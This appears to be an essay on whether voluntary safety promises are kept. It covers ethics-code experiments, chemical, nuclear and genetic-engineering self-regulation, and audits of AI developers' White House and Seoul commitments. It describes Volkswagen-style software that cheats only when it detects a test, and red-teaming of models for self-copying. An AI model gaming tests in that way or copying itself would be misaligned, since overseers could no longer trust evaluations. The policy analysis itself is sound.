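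All these people made the promise themselves, but most employees encounter their company's principles as a document someone else wrote. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) studied that situation in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional body, and its code is meant to guide ethical decisions.

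Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. All participants then answered 11 questions about what they would do in situations taken mostly from real dilemmas, such as whether to report a problem or how much user data to collect. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two groups on any question, among either students or professionals.

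One of the situations resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a car's emissions only when it detected a test. The results imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics (43%) were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment does not show that codes of ethics do nothing. Its groups were so small that an effect as large as that of the best honesty oath would probably have gone unnoticed. The comparison group had also read a general statement about ethics, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a vague one. Nobody asked the participants to promise anything. McNamara and colleagues list several earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect.

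The students' answers varied more with their knowledge of the news than with the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the scandal itself may not explain the gap.

### Do these results apply to companies?

All these experiments measured what individuals did, or said they would do, soon after hearing about the rule. A company has to keep its promise for years, which depends on people with different jobs and interests.

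The most obvious difference between these experiments and AI development is the stakes. Participants in the commons experiments played for cents. In the charity game, always taking the full $10 was worth less than a dollar on average because the researchers paid out only one student's choices per session. An AI developer that delays a model may permanently lose customers. Ostrom's results suggest that the size of the stakes matters, since the defection rate rose from 5% to 13% when participants had more tokens and more reason to cheat. But both rates come from games with tiny payoffs, so they can't be extrapolated to a decision worth billions.

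Shareholders also change the choice. A student who leaves the charity's money alone gives up her own gain, while an executive who delays a launch gives up other people's money and may see breaking the promise as loyalty to investors and staff. The oath for future managers worked best against plainly selfish lies, so it might do little to prevent a breach that feels like a duty. The comparison is imperfect because the lies people still told after taking the oath also benefited the person who heard them, whereas a skipped safety test puts outsiders at risk.

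The people in a company also change. Ostrom's participants had met face to face shortly before they decided whether to keep their word. If the executive who signs a safety commitment leaves two years later, her successor won't have taken part in the conversations behind it. The successor may still feel bound by the commitment, particularly if the company has built it into its procedures, but none of these experiments tested whether people keep promises their predecessors made.

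Companies have some reasons to keep promises that participants in the experiments lacked. Participants decided anonymously, while a developer signs under its own name and may lose the trust of customers, regulators and its own staff if it breaks its word. Companies can also write a promise into contracts and job descriptions, and they expect to deal with each other for much longer than participants did. An experiment in which people break their promises therefore doesn't prove that companies will. The record of companies in other industries is better evidence of whether they would.

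The main difficulty in applying these experiments to AI companies is that the person who makes a promise may not be the one who has to carry it out. In the oath experiments, the same person swore to be honest and then filled in the tax report. In an AI company, an executive may sign the promise, a policy team may write the safety framework, and engineers who took no part in either may run the tests. Those engineers are more like the software developers who read the ACM code than the people who took an oath. Even if they care about the promise, someone else may make the decision. McNamara and colleagues note that Volkswagen's engineers objected to the emissions software but raised their concerns only with management. The company could ask its testers to promise, in specific words, to run each test properly, which would be closer to the conditions in which oaths worked. But testers usually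 don't set the launch date, so the executive who does would also have to make a promise.

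## What happened in other fields where competitors promised to be safe?

Competing companies made joint safety promises long before AI developers did, and researchers have compared some of those promises with what the companies later did. Three American cases differ in who checked whether promises were kept. Chemical companies mostly checked themselves. Nuclear power companies inspected one another, with a federal regulator overseeing them. Molecular biologists who agreed in 1974 to postpone some experiments had no inspectors.

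### Chemical companies after Bhopal

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's own polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could therefore suffer for a careless one's accident, and could do little about this alone.

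In October 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade body, now called the American Chemistry Council, created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Members took on ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The codes required practices but did not specify results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could arguably satisfy it by using less office paper.

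Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association's stated policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

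Responsible Care is unusually easy to study because a separate law has required American manufacturers above a certain size to report each plant's releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency since 1987. The companies measure these releases themselves, but the figures cover both members and non-members of the association and go back to before the programme began.

King and Lenox used reports from 1987 to 1996 covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by toxicity, based on the size of spill that triggers an emergency. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by how far its emissions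 were above or below that level.

Companies were more likely to be members in 1990 if they were large, well known, in a dirtier line of business, or more polluting than others in their line of business. After that, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 standard deviations a year.

King and Lenox also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left the programme. The difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left during those years, so this comparison relied on little data. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to conclude that the programme made members worse, though they were more confident that it hadn't made them better.

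The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. King and Lenox compared the years before and after Responsible Care began and found that the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members. The association could truthfully have pointed to a large fall in pollution after it launched the programme, even though its members' improvement had hardly sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

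Their data allow other explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make members look dirtier than they were. The measure of plant size also depended partly on figures that companies often got wrong. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8, but might enter 8 or 80.

### Did the programme itself make a difference?

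Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of whatever made companies join it. They looked for factors that would affect a company's decision to join but not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying.

In an earlier version of the paper, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger give the example of Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it already has to do some of the work, and joining would also make its Louisiana plant a member. But pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana. If the programme works, plants that become members this way should pollute less than similar plants that aren't members.

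Chemical companies that joined Responsible Care, a voluntary industry programme, promised to improve their safety and environmental performance. A study of 3,278 US plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership instead raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline.

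This method assumes that nothing Dow learns in New Jersey makes it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. If that is wrong, the Louisiana plant would get cleaner for reasons unrelated to Responsible Care. That would make the programme look better than it was, so it probably doesn't explain why the programme looks so bad.

The size of the harm is less certain. The earlier version used 2,735 plants and measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Members looked about 20% worse than non-members before any correction for who joined, but only 3% to 5% worse after it, so most of the gap came from dirtier companies joining. Only the later version found that the programme increased pollution, and neither found that it reduced pollution.

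### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result when they studied accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they counted accidents that killed at least one person or sent at least three to hospital at 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members also ran more hazardous operations.

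To correct for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the law already required it to cut. A company with a high share could join at less extra cost, because it had to cut much of its pollution anyway. The requirement itself shouldn't affect accidents, since equipment that cleans air before it leaves a plant shouldn't change whether a worker falls or a tank explodes. With this correction, they estimate that members had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants each year, 69% fewer than the 4.31 they would have had without the programme.

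Responsible Care may well have prevented accidents, but probably not two-thirds of them. That estimate is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the programme had no significant effect on fatal accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's estimates are also inconsistent. Their model implies that without Responsible Care, members would have had 4.31 accidents of any kind per 100 plants, but 6.70 accidents that involved chemical processes or broke safety rules related to the programme's codes. This is impossible, because the first figure should include all the accidents in the second. A simpler method, which matches members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, gives a reduction of just 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

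If the promise did prevent some accidents, it still did not reduce pollution by the same companies. To explain the difference, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran point to what each improvement costs a company and what the company gets in return.

A plant with fewer accidents pays less for insurance and is less likely to be sued. It can often reduce accidents by getting managers to focus on safety, without buying much equipment, and its workers will cooperate because they are the ones who get hurt. Responsible Care was well suited to focusing managers on safety. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, plants had to audit their own safety, and the heads of leading companies pressed those who had fallen behind at quarterly regional meetings.

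Cutting pollution often means redesigning a production process or installing expensive equipment. Some of the chemicals companies had to report were otherwise unregulated, so a company could spend millions reducing them and gain very little. Signing a promise and sitting through an awkward meeting were apparently not enough to make companies spend that money.

This contrast is useful because the two studies cover the same industry, programme and years, with the same lack of outside checks. If the accident results are even roughly right, a shared promise can get companies to do things that are in their interest but that managers have neglected. AI developers have plenty of safety work like that, such as fixing faults that would annoy paying customers. Delaying a profitable model to protect the public is much more like cutting pollution.

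### What companies gained by joining

Dirtier companies had more reason to join because campaigners, courts and regulators were more likely to target them, and membership offered some protection. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen". After an accident, a member could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. When every company subscribes to the same codes, outsiders also find it harder to tell which ones are trying to follow them.

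This is adverse selection, the tendency of a scheme to attract the participants its organisers least want. In a 2003 comparison of four trade-association programmes, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash found that dirtier companies tended to join programmes that couldn't expel them. King and Lenox found no sign that the problem worsened in Responsible Care after 1990, either through polluters rushing to join or through cleaner companies leaving to avoid being associated with them.

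Self-selection affects which industries adopt codes, as well as which companies join them. According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and the government considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. An industry with a code may therefore have had worse problems to begin with than one without, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the code works.

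Membership also seems to have brought easier treatment from the government. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. The study looked at planned inspections because a plant's current performance doesn't trigger them. Members were still about as likely as non-members to have some kind of inspection, but planned ones are stricter, so members got significantly less attention from regulators.

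If the pollution studies are right, regulators relaxed their checks on companies that were no cleaner than others. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for AI could likewise expect lighter scrutiny. That is a reasonable reward if they behave better, but regulators need evidence of better behavior besides the signature.

The programme may even have weakened the pressure that created it. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company harmed other companies more after a major crisis in the industry, but that this harm shrank once the self-regulatory body existed. Careful companies joined for this protection, but once they had less fear of being blamed for someone else's accident, they also had less reason to push careless companies to improve.

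### What changed when outsiders began to certify members

The pollution findings embarrassed the association, and it changed the programme. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King cites a federal government report that credits his work with Lenox for directly helping Responsible Care. When student journalists covered the research, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

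From 2005, members also had to be certified by an independent auditor. This should have been a good test of whether the lack of an outside check had been the problem. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' emissions with those of other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

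The audit criteria may explain this. According to an earlier draft by Vidovic and colleagues, accredited auditing firms visited a company's headquarters and some of its facilities, and the company had to renew its certificate every three years. It had to have a management system and show progress, but it didn't have to reach any particular level of emissions. An auditor could therefore certify a well-documented system at a plant that polluted heavily, which is an example of the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described.

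Timing may also have mattered. By 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so certification mostly checked that companies were organised to do what the law already required. A statistically insignificant result also doesn't prove that certification had no effect, especially on accidents, which are rare. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expected outside auditors to transform the programme.

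### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power plant in Pennsylvania. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel appointed by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). INPO is a private body funded by the companies themselves, but it does much more checking than Responsible Care ever did.

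INPO sends teams to inspect every American nuclear plant. Around the time of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The teams include experienced staff on loan from other power companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool. These staff may also take ideas back to their own plants.

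The political scientist Joseph Rees tells the history of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere. INPO inspected and rated each plant. It kept the ratings from the public but showed them to the companies' chief executives when they met, so an executive whose plant had done badly was in the room when his peers, who all stood to lose from his mistakes, saw its rating.

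Nuclear companies faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They jointly owned an insurer that considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a badly run plant cost its owner more to insure even if nothing went wrong. Federal law also made reactor owners share part of the liability for a serious accident at any plant. A competitor's accident could therefore leave a nuclear company with a bill as well as the damaged reputation that chemical companies had worried about.

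INPO could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox quote Rees, who called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". By the time they wrote, INPO had twice chosen to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then inspect the plant itself, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

The most important test of how much INPO could do by itself came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not make the needed changes. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty in the control room. Early in 1988, INPO sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

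In this episode, the NRC and INPO were each more useful because of the other. Philadelphia Electric had known for years what the industry's own inspectors at INPO thought, and it still took a government order to stop the plant. But the NRC could close the plant without knowing how to change the way the company ran it. INPO had the expertise and the standing to say that the problem went all the way to the top, and the company could no longer ignore this once the plant was closed.

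Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of nuclear accidents. Senior figures from INPO said much the same to the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon spill, as World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported, though they had an interest in saying so. The evidence is weaker than that on Responsible Care in one respect. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, programmes in concentrated industries usually sign up almost every company at once, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the effect of those rules from INPO's.

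The oil spill commission wanted oil companies to copy the idea, as a supplement to government oversight, but commentators soon pointed out obstacles. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* noted that the oil industry had far more companies than the 26 that owned American reactors, that its technology and working conditions varied more, and that its executives worried about exposing trade secrets. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* added that antitrust law is a bigger concern for oil companies than for regulated utilities. According to King and Lenox's summary of Rees, regulation had also reduced competition between nuclear companies. A utility that sells electricity in its own territory loses little by teaching another utility how to run a reactor. AI developers are few, as the nuclear companies were, but they guard their methods and compete for the same customers.

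### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that bacteria carrying this DNA might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking colleagues around the world to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria.

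The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories for compliance. Yet no laboratory is known to have carried out the forbidden experiments before the moratorium ended in February 1975. That month, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California replaced it with a plan for doing most of the work under precautions suited to the risk.

Competing laboratories waited for several reasons. The promise covered a short list of experiments, so scientists could continue most of their work, and they had to wait only about seven months. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders generally knew one another. Several of those who signed the letter would have been among the first to do the work, so they were giving something up too.

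Biologists also had little to gain from cheating, because they could get credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would reveal the breach. Most US laboratories depended on government grants as well, so they had reason to worry about upsetting the people who decided on the next one. By contrast, a company that skips a safety test can profit from the product without telling anyone that it skipped the test.

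In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines for the laboratories it funded. These had more force than Berg's letter because a laboratory that broke them could lose its funding, but one laboratory still broke them within a year.

Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing a group at Harvard to copy the rat insulin gene. They used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries a gene into bacteria, which the NIH had not yet certified. An NIH committee had backed the plasmid, and the researchers said they had thought it was approved. When they realised it wasn't, they destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified plasmid. They announced their success that spring without mentioning the first attempt. The public learned of it only in September, when the journal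 *Science* reported the breach. A Senate subcommittee then questioned the scientists.

The breach did no known harm, and the NIH certified the plasmid a few months after the researchers had used it. Still, the case suggests that firmer rules do not always get better compliance, since scientists kept an informal request but broke guidelines tied to funding. Other things had also changed by 1977. The rules were long and technical, and a scientist could break one by misunderstanding the state of an approval. Insulin had an obvious market, and some biologists had begun to found companies. Most importantly, the researchers could repeat the experiment within the rules and publish that version, so publication no longer exposed the breach. People inside the laboratory knew about it for months before any outsider did.

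### Comparing the conditions

The table sets out the conditions that seem most likely to explain why these promises fared so differently.

| Condition | Responsible Care before certification | INPO | Moratorium of 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Industry inspectors, with the NRC behind them | Nobody |
| Number of actors | 130 member companies in King and Lenox's data for 1990, 160 by 1996 | 26 companies around 2010 | A small number of laboratories |
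| Visibility of violations | Emissions were public, but comparing companies took years of research | High for inspectors, low for the public | High, if scientists published the work |
| Length of the promise | Indefinite | Indefinite | About seven months |
| Commercial stakes | High for pollution; safety partly paid for itself | Limited by weak competition | Low |
| Shared liability | A shared reputation | A shared reputation, insurer and accident liability | A shared risk of outside regulation |
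| Result | No reduction in pollution; perhaps fewer accidents | Probably safer plants | No known breach |

Three cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several of them change at once. Responsible Care had more members than INPO, but also weaker checks and members with more to lose by complying. The number of participants may matter mainly because it affects other things, such as whether people know each other and notice who isn't taking part. Even in a small group, though, one badly run company out of a few dozen still ignored its peers for years.

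Visibility seems more important, but information can be public without reaching someone who can act on it. Chemical companies' emissions were in a government database throughout the 1990s, but researchers didn't produce a fair comparison between members and non-members until 2000, because they had to allow for toxicity, plant size and line of business. INPO's ratings were secret, but the people who saw them understood them immediately and had a reason to care.

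King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders", who are independent enough to be fair and know enough to judge. Knowing enough is the harder requirement to meet. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. It would be even harder in AI, where safety testing leaves no comparable public record.

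The length of a promise affects how hard it is to keep and how many chances people have to break it. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 could expect to resume them fairly soon. A promise to pause AI development for a few months, over a specific danger and with a date for deciding what comes next, would resemble theirs. Most AI safety promises have no such end and are closer to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, which companies had to keep up through changes of management and shifts in public attention.

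Commercial stakes may best explain whether competitors kept their safety promises, judging by how chemical companies treated accidents and pollution. Low stakes would also help explain why the moratorium held without enforcement. AI developers seem to face stronger commercial pressure than participants in any of the three cases, since a few months' lead can be worth a great deal of money and they don't have protected territories as utilities did.

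Shared liability can offset some of that pressure, depending on what people share. King and Lenox distinguish between a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, and a shared reputation. Fishermen have to leave fish in the water to protect their catch, but companies can protect their reputation either by becoming safer or by persuading the public that they already are. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others.

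Nuclear companies were less able to protect themselves through persuasion. Their insurer charged more for badly run plants, and if a reactor melted down, the owners of other reactors could owe money regardless of public opinion. AI developers are linked mainly by a shared reputation. A scandal at one may bring regulation on all of them, which gives the careful ones some reason to worry about the others, but they don't have to pay one another's damages.

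## How much of what they signed have AI developers done?

AI has no equivalent of the chemical industry's pollution figures, so outsiders checking whether developers kept a promise have to start with what the developers publish about themselves. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined such public disclosures for 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. Seven signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

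### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House text doesn't define what counts as keeping each promise, so Wang and colleagues split its eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the text. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024 for evidence and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what the phrase required, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

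One indicator was the range of dangers that a company's red-teaming covered. To score 1, a company had to show that its red-teaming covered all five areas named in the commitment, including tool use and a model's ability to copy itself.

OpenAI scored 1 because the system card for its o1 model describes outside testers working on every area. Google scored 0 because its technical report on Gemini describes red-teaming for weapons, social harms and other risks, but not for the use of tools. Adobe, for which the researchers found no relevant evidence, also scored 0. Anthropic was the only other company to score 1. That score looks generous, because the reason given for it mentions national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but not a model's ability to copy itself.

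The average company scored 53% across all 30 indicators, although Wang and colleagues give 52% in another version of their paper. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the assessment, scored lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% (or 23%, depending on how Palantir counts) |
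| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and tracing AI content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The average score of 53% counts every indicator equally, so public reporting affects it more than three times as much as rewards for reporting flaws do. The score is not the share of promises that companies kept. If each commitment counts equally instead, the average falls to 49%.

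### What a zero means

Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could keep the other seven without publishing anything about them and still score badly.

This matters most for model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and none got full marks. A company that describes its defences in detail may help a thief get past them. IBM sells security services but did not clearly say that it used them to protect its own models, so it scored zero on all three indicators. It seems more likely that IBM said too little than that it left its models unprotected. Meta, by contrast, said that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence that it had started. Wang and colleagues accept that full openness about security could be harmful, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators,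 so the others could probably have said more.

Eight companies scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws. A zero here is stronger evidence that a company did nothing. Companies usually want outsiders to know about a reward programme, since few people will report a flaw for a reward they haven't heard of.

The 34% average for this commitment still understates how well companies did. The White House text lets a company either set up a new reward scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate requirements. Google, Meta and others only added their AI systems to an existing scheme, so they got half marks despite keeping their promise. If either option is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the promise.

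Public reporting is the best test, because the companies promised to publish. All 16 described what their models could do, which customers would want to know anyway. Only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with weapons, and five published the results of adversarial testing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to publish both. Amazon, Google and Meta described their adversarial testing methods but not the results.

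Even here, a company can score 0 without breaking its promise. The commitment asks for safety evaluations in general and lets companies withhold details that would be irresponsible to publish. Microsoft and Nvidia published safety evaluations but scored 0 because none of the evaluations covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

Some models may also fall outside the promise. The July 2023 version covers models more powerful than the industry frontier, while the September version covers those more powerful than the signatory's own most advanced model. Microsoft signed the July version, and Wang and colleagues scored the company on Phi-4, a small model that probably wasn't ahead of the industry.

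### When a point was easy to earn

Other scores overstate what the companies did. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI all scored 1 for outside red-teaming because they had taken part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a single event in 2023. They had promised to build a detailed testing regime for all major releases. IBM, by contrast, had arranged for an outside company to attack its Granite model but scored 0 because it gave too little information about the work.

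Every company also got a point for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta scored 1 for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues credited helpful steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. That is reasonable for a promise as vague as "protecting children", but it means a point can reflect a small part of what a company does.

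Some companies got points for promises that didn't apply to them. Eight of the 16 had no main model that produced sound or images, and all eight got full marks for watermarking. Wang and colleagues' detailed scores also give Palantir full marks for protecting model weights because it wasn't known to develop frontier models. Elsewhere, the paper lists Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, which is why the table has two averages. Without the points for promises that didn't apply, the overall average would fall from 53% to about 50%.

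Companies can be even more generous when judging their own compliance. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues rejected this claim because they required sharing beyond what the public could see. They still gave Meta the point because it belongs to an industry forum.

In 2024, journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, for an article in *MIT Technology Review*, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on information sharing, public reporting and outside reports of flaws. She also relied on company statements, so the agreement between the two sets of findings is only modest support for either.

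The study measures how much evidence companies published that they were keeping their commitments. It doesn't show what signing changed, because it has no scores for the companies before July 2023 or for any company that hadn't signed. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report within about six months what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it without signing.

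### The Frontier Model Forum

The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced AI systems. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members averaged 74% on the White House commitments, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

Part of this gap is circular, because membership alone earned a company two of the 30 points, for sharing information with other companies and for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Without these two indicators, the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to about 30.

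It is hard to tell how much the forum's members share. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, members signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in their models, threats, and dangerous capabilities. The forum announced the agreement in 2025, after the period Wang and colleagues studied. In February 2026 the forum reported that its members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had done so or what kinds of incident the information covered.

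The forum may have helped its members keep their promises. It publishes technical reports partly for that purpose, and companies that meet regularly may find it more embarrassing to fall behind. But its members are also large companies close to the technical frontier, with more staff to write documents, and the White House commitments fit their business better than they fit Palantir's.

Companies that signed in July 2023 also scored higher on average (69%) than those that signed in September (45%). But six of the seven July signatories are the forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. One company is weak evidence, but Inflection's score doesn't suggest that signing early made much difference by itself.

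Membership of the Frontier Model Forum looks like a better sign of good conduct than membership of Responsible Care was, but the comparison isn't quite fair. King and Lenox measured pollution, while Wang and colleagues measured what companies said about their own work. A company that wants a reputation for safety has reason both to join the forum and to publish a lot.

### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025. This promise is much easier to check than most of the White House commitments.

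An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of these documents, shows that around the deadline nine of the 16 original signatories had published a framework, and xAI had published a draft. The table combines this early list with the version METR had online in December 2025.

| What they published | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| A framework around the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
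| A draft around the deadline, a full version later | xAI | None |
| A framework later | None | Nvidia |
| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM summarised its existing practices but gave no framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now called Z.ai).

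On a strict count, nine of the original 16 companies (56%) kept this promise on time. That figure overstates the effect of signing, since Anthropic had already met the promise by publishing its first framework in September 2023, eight months before it signed in Seoul.

Other companies published their first framework within days of the deadline. It would be a strange coincidence if they had all been about to publish anyway. The timing is probably the best evidence that a shared promise made AI developers do something they would otherwise have done later or not at all. But the deadline and the approaching summit, where a missing document would have been awkward, may have mattered as much as the signature. Publishing a framework is also far easier than delaying a model to follow it.

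### A published framework can still be weak

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul commitments, reached a harsher verdict soon after the deadline, finding that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had fallen short of at least one part of the promise. That count shows little about how far each company had got. Mistral had published nothing, xAI had a draft, and Meta had a complete framework whose contents didn't satisfy the group.

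A company could keep the promise with a weak framework. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, an early commentary, noted that the text doesn't settle where a company should set its thresholds or whether its safeguards are good enough. These are the most important parts of a framework, but also the hardest to write into a joint commitment.

Both problems appeared in frameworks that companies later published. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) called Meta's framework relatively comprehensive and the only one to define its thresholds by outcomes. But it judged that Meta had set the trigger for safeguards too high and hadn't made clear who would decide. xAI set numerical thresholds, but only for a narrow range of risks, and its framework didn't specify how crossing one would lead to safeguards. Under such a framework, a company could measure a dangerous capability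 as required and still release the model unchanged.

Judgements like these can also date quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from 2026.

### Grading nine developers

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July, is the most recent of these comparisons. It covers nine developers and uses 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public sources, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it.

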